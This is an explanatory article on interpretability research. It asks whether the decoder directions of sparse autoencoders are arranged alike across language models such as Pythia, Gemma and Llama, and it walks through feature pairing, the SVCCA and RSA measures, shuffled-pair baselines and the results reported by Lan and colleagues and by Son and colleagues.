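# Cross-model agreement in sparse autoencoder feature geometry as evidence against random organisation

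## What would it mean for features to be arranged at random?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to reconstruct a language model's internal activity using only a few of its many units at a time. The units often respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a month of the year. Each unit has a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. Several studies have compared these directions across models and reported that they form similar patterns. If the same pattern appears in separately trained models, chance seems a poor explanation, so the agreement can serve as evidence that language models do not arrange what they represent at random.

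### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector for every token, which is a list of d numbers, where d is the number of dimensions of the activation space. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running activation vector called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70m, a small research model, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) includes both in a study of whether SAE directions form similar patterns in different models.

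Much interpretability research assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in this space, and that the concept is more strongly present the further the activation vector extends along that direction. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model deals with far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the model uses more directions than it has dimensions, and that these directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks do this in training, at least in some regimes.

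Overlapping directions interfere with one another. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, illustrates this with five directions in a plane, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. When two neighbouring concepts are both active at strength 1, reading off the first gives 1.31 instead of 1, because part of the second leaks into the reading. In larger spaces the leaks can stay small, because the number of directions that can all be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and only a few concepts are active on any one token.

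### What a sparse autoencoder does

The directions that a model uses are not visible in its activations, and an SAE is one way to estimate them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the following form. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a code f(x), and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

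x̂ = b_d + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here W_e, b_e and b_d are weights and offsets that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code has one number for each of the n units, and n is usually several times larger than d. Training pushes x̂ towards x and penalises the total size of the numbers in the code, so most of them end up at zero. The resulting code is sparse, with only a few units active for each token. In their main example, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 units on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. The same equations work for the residual stream, where Lan and colleagues made their comparisons using SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 units.

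A feature is one of these units, together with the inputs that activate it and its decoder direction. The decoder direction is the vector dᵢ that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and the SAE's dictionary is the full set of these directions. Researchers usually interpret a feature from the tokens that activate it, but its position in the space is given by its decoder direction. The standard measure of the angle between two decoder directions is their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosines between all pairs of directions describe the dictionary's relative geometry, and they stay the same if the whole space rotates.

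### Random organisation

Random organisation is the hypothesis that where a feature's direction lies has nothing to do with what the feature means. One way to make this exact is to imagine taking a finished dictionary, keeping its directions, and dealing them out again to the features in a random order. Under random organisation, training was just as likely to produce the reshuffled dictionary as the actual one. The feature for Tuesday could have had the direction that now belongs to a feature for computer code, and the other way round. (This is a statement about the odds before training. Once a model has finished training, its later layers depend on the directions it has, and swapping two of them would do damage.)

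Feature directions can form regular shapes under the random organisation hypothesis. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, they formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. Even a dictionary made of perfect pentagons would be randomly organised if concepts were assigned to the corners arbitrarily. Evidence against the hypothesis has to show a link between a feature's position and its meaning.

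The simplest randomly organised dictionary is a random dictionary, in which every direction is drawn independently and uniformly from all possible directions. If we choose coordinates so that the first of two random vectors of length 1 lies along an axis, the cosine between them is the second vector's coordinate on that axis. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average cosine is 0. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is about 0.044 for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m and 0.021 for the 2,304 of Gemma-2-2B.

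In a random dictionary, nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. At 512 dimensions, about 95% of cosines fall between −0.09 and 0.09. But the Pythia SAEs in Lan and colleagues' main comparison have 32,768 features each, or about 537 million pairs, and the largest cosine among that many random pairs would be about 0.26. A single pair of related features with a cosine of 0.2 is therefore not evidence of organisation, but a general tendency for related features to have higher cosines would be.

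### Why superposition leaves the arrangement open

The pressure to limit interference may only weakly constrain how a model arranges its features. According to a bound in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the average squared cosine between n directions of length 1 in d dimensions cannot fall below (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). For 32,768 directions in 512 dimensions, this gives a minimum root-mean-square cosine of 0.0438, compared with 0.0442 for random directions. By this measure, random directions are almost as good as the best possible design, so careful placement would reduce interference only slightly. Even the best design would not determine which concept gets which direction. The survey notes that bounds of this kind limit the possible arrangements without predicting which one training selects.

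Jake Mendel argues in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) that this gap matters. Suppose someone described an activation space by listing its features and when each one fires, and added that for their placement "any nearly orthogonal overcomplete basis will do". On the plain superposition picture, this description would omit nothing important. Mendel claims it would omit a great deal, because a copy of the space built from it would hold less information that a model could use. The post cites maps of decoder directions in which features with related meanings sit close together. Bricken and colleagues had reported the same from their own map.

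In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the months of the year lie in calendar order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, an especially clear departure from randomness. Twelve points placed at random on a circle would fall into that order, in either direction, about once in 20 million tries.

It is less clear how common such cases are. A co-author of the circle paper replied in the comments under Mendel's post that the team had looked at about 2,000 clusters of features from Mistral 7B, and that only the days and the months seemed clearly interesting. The co-author added that the search method might have missed others. Mendel suspected that it had, because a circle fits in two dimensions and is easy to see on a plot, so researchers find circles first. Unlike a search within one dictionary, a comparison between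 models offers a check that doesn't depend on a person recognising a shape or judging which features are related.

### From agreement to non-randomness

Suppose two features of model A have counterparts in model B that fire on the same tokens. If model A is randomly organised, the cosine between its two features depends on chance in that model's training run and does not help predict the cosine between their counterparts. Over many such pairs, the two sets of cosines should be unrelated. This holds even if only one of the models is randomly organised, so real agreement would count against randomness in either model. Disagreement would be much less conclusive, since each model might have a meaningful arrangement of its own.

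In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report a small experiment that illustrates this reasoning. They trained networks to sort inputs into classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, so the class directions had to overlap. They then compared the cosines among these directions across 45 pairs of networks with different seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the random starting weights). When the inputs for different classes were statistically independent, the arrangement varied widely from seed to seed. When neighbouring classes in a ring tended to be active together, the arrangements were nearly identical. Inputs altered to fool one network also fooled the other network in the pair 5% of the time in the independent case and 98% of the time in the ring.

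We can infer non-randomness from agreement only if two conditions hold. The first is that the method of comparison must not itself create the agreement. This experiment meets that condition by design, because each class has a name and nobody had to search for its counterpart in the other network. SAE features have no names, so researchers must first pair them, usually by activation correlation, which measures how similarly two features fire on the same text. They often discard the pairs that look poor. If this procedure favours pairs whose directions already correspond, it will produce some of the agreement.

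The second condition is that the models are independent enough. A model and a fine-tuned version of it (the same model after further training) may agree closely because one inherited its arrangement from the other, even if that arrangement is arbitrary. Models trained on the same text may also agree because of the text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found that when small networks learn which words occur together in internet text, related words form clusters and cycles of the kind seen in language models. Such an arrangement is not random, because position goes with meaning, but agreement on it might reflect the text more than how the models compute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) gives a reason not to read too much into a shape. It found that the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B behaves like seven separate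 states, and that the stretches between the days encode neither the time of day nor uncertainty about which day it is.

### Same features, same arrangement, same space

Two models can agree in several ways. One is to have the same features, meaning that each feature in one model has a counterpart in the other that fires on the same tokens. This depends only on when the features fire, so it could be true even if both models' features were arranged at random.

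Two models have the same arrangement if the cosine between any two features in one is also close to the cosine between their counterparts in the other. This is the claim that bears on random organisation. It can hold for only part of a dictionary. A feature and its counterpart need not point the same way, and comparing their directions would mean little, since each model has its own coordinate system and often its own number of dimensions.

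A stronger possibility is that the models have the same activation space up to rotation, so that a single rotation would turn model A's activation vector for every token into model B's. Rotating A's dictionary would then produce a dictionary that worked equally well for B, with the same features in the same arrangement. In practice, a shared space does not guarantee matching dictionaries, because two SAEs may divide it into different features. Matching dictionaries do not guarantee a shared space either. If every cosine matches, the dictionaries are the same up to a rotation or reflection, but the activations also depend on how strongly each feature fires and on whatever part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct.

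Researchers usually discuss such claims under the name "universality". Lan and colleagues adopt a distinction from Chughtai, Chan and Nanda between strong and weak forms of universality. In the strong form, models trained in similar ways develop the same features and the same circuits (the connected steps of a computation). In the weak form, they share general principles but carry them out differently. Lan and colleagues place their own hypothesis nearer the weak form. They propose that SAEs of different models may learn different features, but that the spaces these features span are similar after allowing for rotation. The weak form can still contradict random organisation if the models share a relationship between meaning and position. Even strong evidence that two models have the same features cannot contradict it unless the directions of those features are also compared.

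## How are features from two models paired and compared?

Researchers who compare two models do not know in advance which features correspond, and each model has its own coordinate system. Lan and colleagues therefore first pair features that fire on the same tokens, without using the features' directions. They then measure how similarly the paired features are arranged, which gives the paired score. Son, Rathore and colleagues used the same procedure to compare Gemma-2-2B with the larger Gemma-2-9B in *Semantic Convergence* (2025).

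### Arbitrary order and arbitrary rotation

The order of units in an SAE is arbitrary. Swapping units 5 and 900, along with their encoder weights and decoder directions, would not change what the SAE computes. Feature 5 in one SAE is therefore no more likely to match feature 5 in another than to match any other feature there, and it may have no match at all. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) faced the same problem with image-recognition networks, where neurons can also be reordered within a layer. They asked how closely two networks would line up if the neurons of one could be put in any order.

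The orientation of the activation space is largely arbitrary too. Apart from some details of normalisation, a model would still produce the same text if its whole residual stream were rotated along with all the weights that read from it and write to it. There is therefore little reason to expect two training runs to produce the same orientation.

*Features of SAEs are universal*, a 2026 post by an independent researcher, illustrates this with nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. The researcher applied an SAE trained on one copy to the activations of the others. At every layer from the second block onward, the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation. After the researcher fitted a separate rotation at each layer for each pair of models, the reconstruction accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance, depending on the layer. The fitted rotations looked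 like random ones. (The post also reports cosines of about 0.9 between the unrotated decoder directions of different copies. That is hard to square with random rotations, so the result needs checking.)

Pairing the features deals with their arbitrary order. Lan and colleagues handle the arbitrary orientation of each space by using measures that give the same score however either space is rotated.

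### Pairing features by when they fire

The procedure starts with one layer from each model and an SAE trained on each of those layers. Lan and colleagues run the same text through both models. For the Pythia models they used 100 passages of up to 300 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for a total of about 30,000 tokens. Each feature then has a list of numbers that records how strongly it fired on each token. The activation correlation between feature i of model A and feature j of model B is the Pearson correlation between their two lists:

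r(i, j) = mean over tokens t of (aᵢ(t) − āᵢ)(bⱼ(t) − b̄ⱼ), divided by sᵢsⱼ

Here aᵢ(t) is how strongly feature i fires on token t, āᵢ is its average over the tokens and sᵢ is its standard deviation; the b terms are the same quantities for feature j. The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Li and colleagues chose it because doubling all of one feature's activations doesn't change it. They also tried mutual information, which detects more kinds of dependence, and found that seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

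SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so the correlation between two features mainly reflects how often they fire on the same tokens. Suppose two features each fire on 30 of the 30,000 tokens, always at the same strength, and share 24 of those tokens. Their correlation is 0.80, almost exactly the share of firings that coincide. A feature that never fires in the sample has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlations are undefined and the procedure cannot pair it. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that does not subtract the averages and always lies between 0 and 1. For features as rare as those in the example, it gives nearly the same value.

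The formula requires the numbers at each position in the two lists to refer to the same piece of text, so both models must share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer kept "sunflower" whole and another split it into "sun" and "flower", the lists would differ in length and their positions would no longer correspond. In practice, this limits the comparison to closely related models, such as two Pythia models, two Gemma models, or Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Lan and colleagues also tried pairing features by meaning alone, but the results were good only for some examples.

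Lan and colleagues pair each feature of model A with the feature of model B that has the highest correlation with it. For two Pythia SAEs with 32,768 features each, this involves about 1.07 billion correlations.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues had already searched for matching neurons in this way across five GPT-2 models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly rotating the other model's layer. They called the difference between a neuron's best correlations in the two searches its excess correlation. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model had an excess above 0.5, a threshold for which they saw no principled justification. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used the same search and threshold to follow such neurons through training. Lan and colleagues compare SAE features instead because a single neuron often responds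 to several unrelated things.

### Many-to-one and one-to-one pairing

Pairing each feature of model A with its best match in model B may give several features the same match. This is called many-to-one pairing. One-to-one pairing uses each feature at most once and can be done in more than one way.

Suppose model A has features P and Q, and model B has features R and S. P has a correlation of 0.9 with R and 0.8 with S, while Q has a correlation of 0.85 with R and 0.1 with S. Many-to-one pairing matches each feature in A to its most correlated feature in B, so P and Q are both paired with R. Son and colleagues build one-to-one pairs by repeatedly choosing the highest correlation among the features that are still unpaired. This pairs P with R, then Q with S, which have a correlation of 0.1. Li and colleagues look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, which here pairs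 P with S and Q with R. In their main results, Lan and colleagues start from the many-to-one pairs and remove those in which features share a partner.

Complete one-to-one pairing can force poor matches. If one network uses six neurons to represent faces and another uses five, as Li and colleagues suggested might happen, the sixth neuron must be paired with something almost unrelated. Many-to-one pairing avoids this but distorts the geometry, because two model A features that share a partner are at distance zero in model B, however far apart they are in model A. Lan and colleagues suspect that this adds noise. Many-to-one pairing also depends on which model the matching starts from, since a feature's best partner may itself have a better match elsewhere.

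### Which pairs are kept

Lan and colleagues do not expect every feature to have a counterpart, so they discard pairs that look poor. They describe each feature by the five tokens on which it fires most strongly in the sample text, and apply these filters:

- They remove a pair if any of these top tokens is a punctuation mark on their list, a space, a line break, or a marker for padding or the end of a text.
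- The two features must have at least one top token in common.
- The activation correlation must be at least 0.1.
- In the main results, no two features may share a partner.

Lan and colleagues use the punctuation filter because a model's activation at one token also carries information about the tokens before it. A feature that fires on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may be tracking names, and one that fires on the exclamation mark in "that cat ate!" may be tracking food. The two features could have similar top tokens but represent different things. The list of excluded tokens is incomplete, and Lan and colleagues note that colons and brackets remain.

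The filters remove most of the dictionary. When Lan and colleagues compared layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, they started with 32,768 features. Removing punctuation and similar features left 8,170 pairs, and removing shared partners left 4,796, about 15% of the original number. For most comparisons they kept between 10% and 30%. The paired score therefore covers only a selected part of each dictionary, and the selection raises the score.

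Lan and colleagues also score smaller groups of pairs that share a theme, such as emotions or the calendar. They had GPT-4 suggest keywords for each theme and removed the ambiguous ones by hand. A feature belongs to the group if one of the keywords is among its top tokens.

### Lining up the decoder directions

The remaining steps use only the SAEs' weights. Lan and colleagues write each decoder direction as a row of numbers and stack the rows into one matrix per model, X and Y. They order the rows so that each row of X and the same row of Y hold the directions of one feature pair. The rows must correspond in this way, but the columns do not have to. For the two Pythia layers, both matrices have 4,796 rows, while X has 512 columns and Y has 768.

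Pairing features by activation does not guarantee a high score. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even when two SAEs reconstruct the same activations perfectly, a feature in one can fire in exact proportion to a feature in the other while their directions are perpendicular. Two features can also point the same way and never fire together. The proof shows only what is possible, however. Trained SAEs may behave differently, so pairing by activation could still favour features whose directions correspond.

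SVCCA and RSA, the two measures that Lan and colleagues apply to X and Y, usually compare how two systems respond to the same inputs. Each row then stands for one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, so researchers know which rows to pair. When the rows are features, researchers have to estimate the pairing, which is a new step in this kind of analysis, and any error in the pairing affects the score.

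### SVCCA

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis to compare layers of neural networks. They represented each neuron by its responses to a fixed set of images and tested whether two layers carried similar information, even if no single neuron in one matched a neuron in the other. They also compared a network during training with its finished form and found that the layers nearest the input settled first.

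The method has two stages. Singular value decomposition breaks each matrix into components, ordered by how much of the matrix's variation each explains. Raghu and colleagues keep enough components to explain 99% of the variation and discard the rest as mostly noise. Canonical correlation analysis then looks for a weighted combination of the components of X and another of the components of Y that correlate as strongly as possible. If X and Y now stand for the reduced matrices, and a and b for the two sets of weights, the highest correlation is:

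ρ₁ = max over a and b of aᵀΣ_XY b / √(aᵀΣ_XX a · bᵀΣ_YY b)

Σ_XX and Σ_YY hold the covariances within each matrix, and Σ_XY those between the two. The search then repeats, each time requiring the new combinations to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This gives a series of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρₘ, where m is the number of components in the smaller set. The SVCCA score is their average:

SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ)/m

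When the rows are features, each combination is like an axis through the space, and every feature has a position along it. One axis of model A might have calendar features at one end and features for computer code at the other. A high ρ₁ means that the counterparts of those features lie in nearly the same relative positions along some axis of model B. The average is high only if this is true of most axes. With few features and many axes, even unrelated matrices can have high correlations, so a score means little without a baseline.

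Rotating the components or stretching them by different amounts in different directions does not change SVCCA's correlations, so SVCCA does not compare angles or distances directly. If four features lie at the corners of a square in model A, and their counterparts lie at the corners of a rectangle three times as long as it is wide in model B, SVCCA gives a perfect score of 1. It also weights every retained component equally, so a minor axis of variation counts as much as the main one. A high score therefore shows only that the two arrangements correspond after linear stretching, not that their cosines match.

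### RSA

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain recordings to one another and to computer models. The review *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early application, which compared humans and monkeys looking at the same images. The human data came from brain scans and the monkey data from recordings of single neurons, so researchers could not tell which part of a scan corresponded to which neuron. But within each dataset they could measure how far apart the activity patterns for any two images were, and they could compare the resulting tables of distances without matching neurons. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes such a table as showing which distinctions between stimuli a system emphasises.

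Lan and colleagues use features in place of images. This brings back a version of the matching problem that RSA was designed to avoid, because the table for model A is comparable with the table for model B only if the same row stands for corresponding features. For features i and j with decoder directions xᵢ and xⱼ, the entry in model A's table is the straight-line distance between them:

Dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

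The RSA score is the Spearman correlation between the entries of the two tables, counting each pair of features once. To calculate it, one ranks the distances in each table from smallest to largest and correlates the ranks. If N is the number of distances in each table, and δ is the difference between the two ranks of a given pair of features, then without ties the score is:

RSA = 1 − 6Σδ²/(N(N² − 1))

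Lan and colleagues use straight-line distance in their formula, although they also mention Pearson correlation in their settings as a measure of similarity between features. The choice may matter little, since Son and colleagues tried Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and straight-line distance and found no significant change in their results.

For directions of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so ranking the distances is the same as ranking the cosines in reverse. This makes RSA a more direct test than SVCCA of whether two dictionaries have the same relative geometry. Rotation and overall scale do not affect the RSA score and, because it uses only ranks, neither does any stretching that keeps the distances in the same order. The square and the rectangle, which SVCCA scores as identical, have an RSA score of 0.87.

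RSA gives every pair of features the same weight. The 4,796 features from the Pythia comparison form about 11.5 million pairs. Twelve features for the months of the year would contribute only 66 of these, so the score would barely change even if the months were arranged identically in both models. If most features are nearly perpendicular to one another, as superposition suggests, most distances are close to 1.41, and the score depends largely on small differences among them. The RSA score can therefore be low even when small groups of related features are arranged very similarly in both models.

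### An example with four features

Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 fire on mentions of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and feature 4 fires on computer code. In both models, the weekday features are close together and the code feature is far from all three. The table gives the distance between each pair of features, with its rank in brackets. The last column shows model B with features 3 and 4 mistakenly swapped.

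| Features | Model A | Model B | Model B, with 3 and 4 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 (2) | 0.9 (3) | 0.9 (3) |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 (3) | 0.8 (2) | 1.3 (4) |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 (1) | 0.6 (1) | 1.5 (6) |
| 1 and 4 | 1.4 (5) | 1.3 (4) | 0.8 (2) |
| 2 and 4 | 1.3 (4) | 1.5 (6) | 0.6 (1) |
| 3 and 4 | 1.5 (6) | 1.4 (5) | 1.4 (5) |

With the correct pairing, the ranks differ by 1, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 8. There are six distances, so the score is 1 − (6 × 8)/(6 × 35), or 0.77. Some details differ between the models, such as which weekday is furthest from computer code, but the weekdays are grouped together in both.

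After the swap, the squared differences add up to 46 and the score falls to −0.31, although model B's four directions and the distances between them have not changed. Model B's code feature is now paired with model A's Wednesday feature, so Tuesday and Wednesday are close together in model A, but their assigned counterparts are far apart in model B. SVCCA also depends on the pairing, because it correlates the positions of features along two axes, row by row.

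Lan and colleagues use this dependence to test their scores. They shuffle the pairing at random, often 100 times, changing only which features are paired and keeping both sets of directions the same. The scores of these shuffled pairings form the shuffled-pair baseline. The p-value is the share of shuffled pairings that score at least as high as the real one, and they treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

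## What did the comparisons between language models find?

Lan and colleagues found that paired features scored far above the shuffled-pair baseline in almost every pair of layers they compared. For two Gemma models of different sizes, the SVCCA score reached 0.70, against 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The RSA score, which depends more directly on the cosines between features, was only 0.195. Son and colleagues later got similar numbers for the same two models.

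### Models, dictionaries and text

The main comparisons cover four pairs of models:

- Pythia-70m (6 layers) and Pythia-160m (12 layers)
- Gemma-1-2B (18 layers) and Gemma-2-2B (26 layers)
- Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (42 layers)
- Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B (32 layers each)

Lan and colleagues also compared each of two Gemma models with its instruct version, which had further training to follow instructions.

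All of these comparisons used SAEs that other groups had already trained and released. The Pythia SAEs, from the research group EleutherAI, have 32,768 features each, and the Gemma SAEs have 16,384. The Llama SAEs differ in both size and activation function, with 65,536 features for Llama 3 and 32,768 for Llama 3.1.

To pair the features, Lan and colleagues ran 22,500 tokens through the Gemma models and 10,000 through the Llama models, compared with 30,000 for the Pythia models. These samples are small for dictionaries of this size. The Llama 3 SAE has more than six features for every token in its sample, so many of its features probably fired only a few times. Two features that each fire only once in the sample, on the same token, have a correlation of 1 whatever they do on other text. The choice of sample seems to matter little, at least for the Pythia models. Their scores were similar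 with 90,000 tokens, except at one outlying layer, and when text from RedPajama, another large text collection, replaced OpenWebText.

Lan and colleagues say they typically kept about 20% of feature pairs after filtering. Their published counts give somewhat lower averages, about 13% across the 55 pairs of Pythia layers (ranging from 6% to 23%) and about 18% across the 24 pairs of Gemma-1 and Gemma-2 layers.

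### Scores for whole layers

The table gives the whole-layer scores that Lan and colleagues highlight, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets where they report one.

| Models and layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (layer 11) and Gemma-2-9B (layer 21) | typically 20% | 0.70 (0.009) | 0.195 (0.0004) |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B (layer 25 of both) | 7% | 0.30 | not reported |
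| Gemma-1-2B and its instruct version (layer 12 of both) | about 50% | 0.84 (0.008) | 0.25 (0.0004) |

The highest scores came from comparing Gemma-1-2B with its instruct version. They are the least informative about random organisation, because the instruct version could have inherited its arrangement from the original. The comparison is more useful for showing how high the scores can go. Even between these closely related models, half of the pairs dropped out and the RSA score was only 0.25.

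Lan and colleagues found something similar when they compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruct version at layers 9, 20 and 31. SVCCA scores were higher for layers at similar depths. RSA scores were low unless both SAEs came from the same layer.

The comparison between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B is stronger evidence, because neither model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. The two models also differ in depth and number of dimensions (2,304 and 3,584), so the agreement doesn't require identical architectures.

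The Llama result is harder to interpret. Its SVCCA score of 0.30 is low compared with the Gemma scores, even though the paired features had an average activation correlation of 0.66. Layer 25 is fairly late in a 32-layer model, and later layers scored lower in the other models. Lan and colleagues could not choose another layer because the library they used offered only one SAE for Llama 3 at the time. The two SAEs also differ in size and type. The late layer, the differences between the SAEs, or a real difference between the models could have lowered the score.

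Nearly all p-values outside layer 0 were between 0.00 and 0.01 for the Pythia models and for Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, based on 100 shuffles. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Lan and colleagues ran only ten shuffles, at a single pair of layers, because the larger models took longer to process. Ten shuffles are too few for a precise p-value, but the gap between 0.70 and 0.009 is so wide that more shuffles would be unlikely to change the conclusion. The p-values do not show how much of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the pairs.

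### Agreement is highest in the middle layers

In all three pairs of models that Lan and colleagues compared across many layers, the middle layers had the highest scores. For the Pythia models, the highest scores were between layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-70m and layers 4 to 7 of Pythia-160m. Scores were lower in the early and late layers, but late layers still tended to match other late layers best. The last layer of Pythia-70m was more similar to the later layers of Pythia-160m than to that model's earlier layers, and layer 17 of Gemma-1-2B, its last, was most similar to the later layers of Gemma-2-2B.

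Layer 0, the first layer of each model, is an exception to this agreement. Its scores were not statistically significant against any layer of the other model, and Lan and colleagues left it out of their main results. They suggest that layer 0 may contain few meaningful features, that early layers may lack content, and that late layers may be too specialised to match well, but they did not test these explanations. They note that other researchers have had the most success steering models (changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations) in the middle layers.

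The layer results also show that many pairs do not guarantee a high score. Between layer 10 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B, 3,874 pairs passed the filters, more than the 3,553 between layers 12 and 14 of the same models, which are among the better matches. Yet Lan and colleagues describe layer 2's similarity to the other model's layers as very low. Two layers can evidently have many features that fire on the same tokens without those features being arranged in the same way.

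A high average activation correlation does not guarantee a high SVCCA score either. Lan and colleagues mention a set of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only 0.03. However, some low scores may result from the way features were paired. With many-to-one pairing, layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m also had an SVCCA score of 0.03. Removing pairs with shared partners raised that score to 0.35, but made only a small difference for most other layers. The large change at one pair of layers is a reason for caution about any single result, though the broad pattern across many layers is less vulnerable.

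The choice of SAE also matters. Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs for the two Pythia models in several sizes, using 100 million tokens instead of the roughly 8 billion that EleutherAI had used. With these SAEs, typically only about 2% to 4% of pairs passed the filters. SVCCA scores between the two models were moderately high at some layers, but RSA scores were very low. Dictionary size had no consistent effect.

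### Groups of features with a shared theme

The table gives Lan and colleagues' scores for their themed groups in two comparisons: layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 5 of Pythia-160m, and layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B with layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. The number of features is in brackets.

| Group | SVCCA, Pythia | RSA, Pythia | SVCCA, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (228) | 0.10 (228) | 0.46 (228) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (126) | 0.09 (126) | 0.54 (105) |
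| Nature | 0.50 (46) | 0.22 (46) | 0.30 (51) |
| Countries | 0.72 (32) | 0.10 (32) | 0.39 (21) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (31) | 0.18 (31) | 0.66 (36) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (24) | 0.46 (24) | 0.60 (35) |
| Month names | not reported | 0.76 (32) | not reported |

All but one of these scores are significant against 1,000 shuffles of the same features. The exception is the countries group in the Gemma models, which has a p-value of 0.07 and only 21 features. The same group has one of the highest SVCCA scores in the Pythia models, so a result for one theme may not hold for another pair of models.

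SVCCA gives higher scores to small groups even when the pairing is random. In the Pythia comparison, the average score for shuffled pairs is 0.05 for the 228 time features and 0.15 for the 24 emotion features. The table therefore doesn't show that emotions (0.83) match better than whole layers of the Gemma-2 models (0.70). It also contains fewer independent results than rows, because the calendar keywords are a subset of the time keywords.

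Lan and colleagues say that features with a shared theme match better than other features, and every themed group scored higher than randomly selected sets of features of the same size. But the features in a random set may not fire on the same tokens. A fairer comparison would use random groups of pairs whose activations are just as well correlated, and they suggest a test of this kind for future work. Without it, the high scores could be typical of well-matched pairs in general, whatever their theme.

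The theme labels are also less precise than they sound. Of the 24 emotion features in Pythia-70m, four had "free" among their top tokens, as many as had "pain", and "kind" appeared once. Both "free" and "kind" often have nothing to do with emotion. Lan and colleagues counted these words to check that no single keyword dominated the group, and none did, but some of the 24 features may still have little to do with emotions.

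The RSA score of 0.76 for month names is the strongest sign in the study that two models place related features at similar relative distances, but it does not show that both models arrange the months in calendar order. With 32 features and 12 names, some features must share a month. If features for the same month are close together in both models and features for different months are further apart, the score will be high whatever order the months are in. Position would still be linked to meaning, but in a simpler way than through a shared calendar order. The result also does not extend to other words about time. The calendar group, which includes words such as "week", "tomorrow" and "winter" but no month names, has an RSA score of 0.09.

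### A second comparison of the Gemma models

Son and colleagues tested whether the agreement held between models of very different sizes. Their highest scores were 0.73 for SVCCA, between layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 19 of Gemma-2-9B, and 0.22 for RSA. Shuffled pairs had average SVCCA scores between 0.005 and 0.034.

Both SVCCA and RSA scores were highest in the middle layers and lower in the early and late ones. Neighbouring pairs of middle layers scored 0.64 to 0.71 on SVCCA, so the peak of 0.73 is not an isolated result. Early layers scored about 0.35, and layer 39 of the larger model, the last one compared, averaged 0.37. RSA scores were between 0.15 and 0.20 in the middle layers and below 0.08 in the early and late layers. Many-to-one pairing lowered the highest SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.69.

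These results make it unlikely that the earlier scores were an artifact of one team's code or choice of layers. They are weaker evidence that the method is sound, because both teams chose feature pairs by activation correlation and filtered them before measuring the geometry. If that procedure inflates the scores, it would have done so in both studies.

Son and colleagues also found that the highest activation correlations can occur between layers whose features are arranged least alike. Before filtering, the highest average correlation was 0.70, between layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 39 of Gemma-2-9B. After filtering, the comparisons of layer 2 with layer 2 and layer 6 with layer 6 were among the highest. These comparisons mostly involve early or late layers, where SVCCA and RSA scores are low. This pattern would not appear if the method gave a high geometric score to every set of well-correlated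 pairs.

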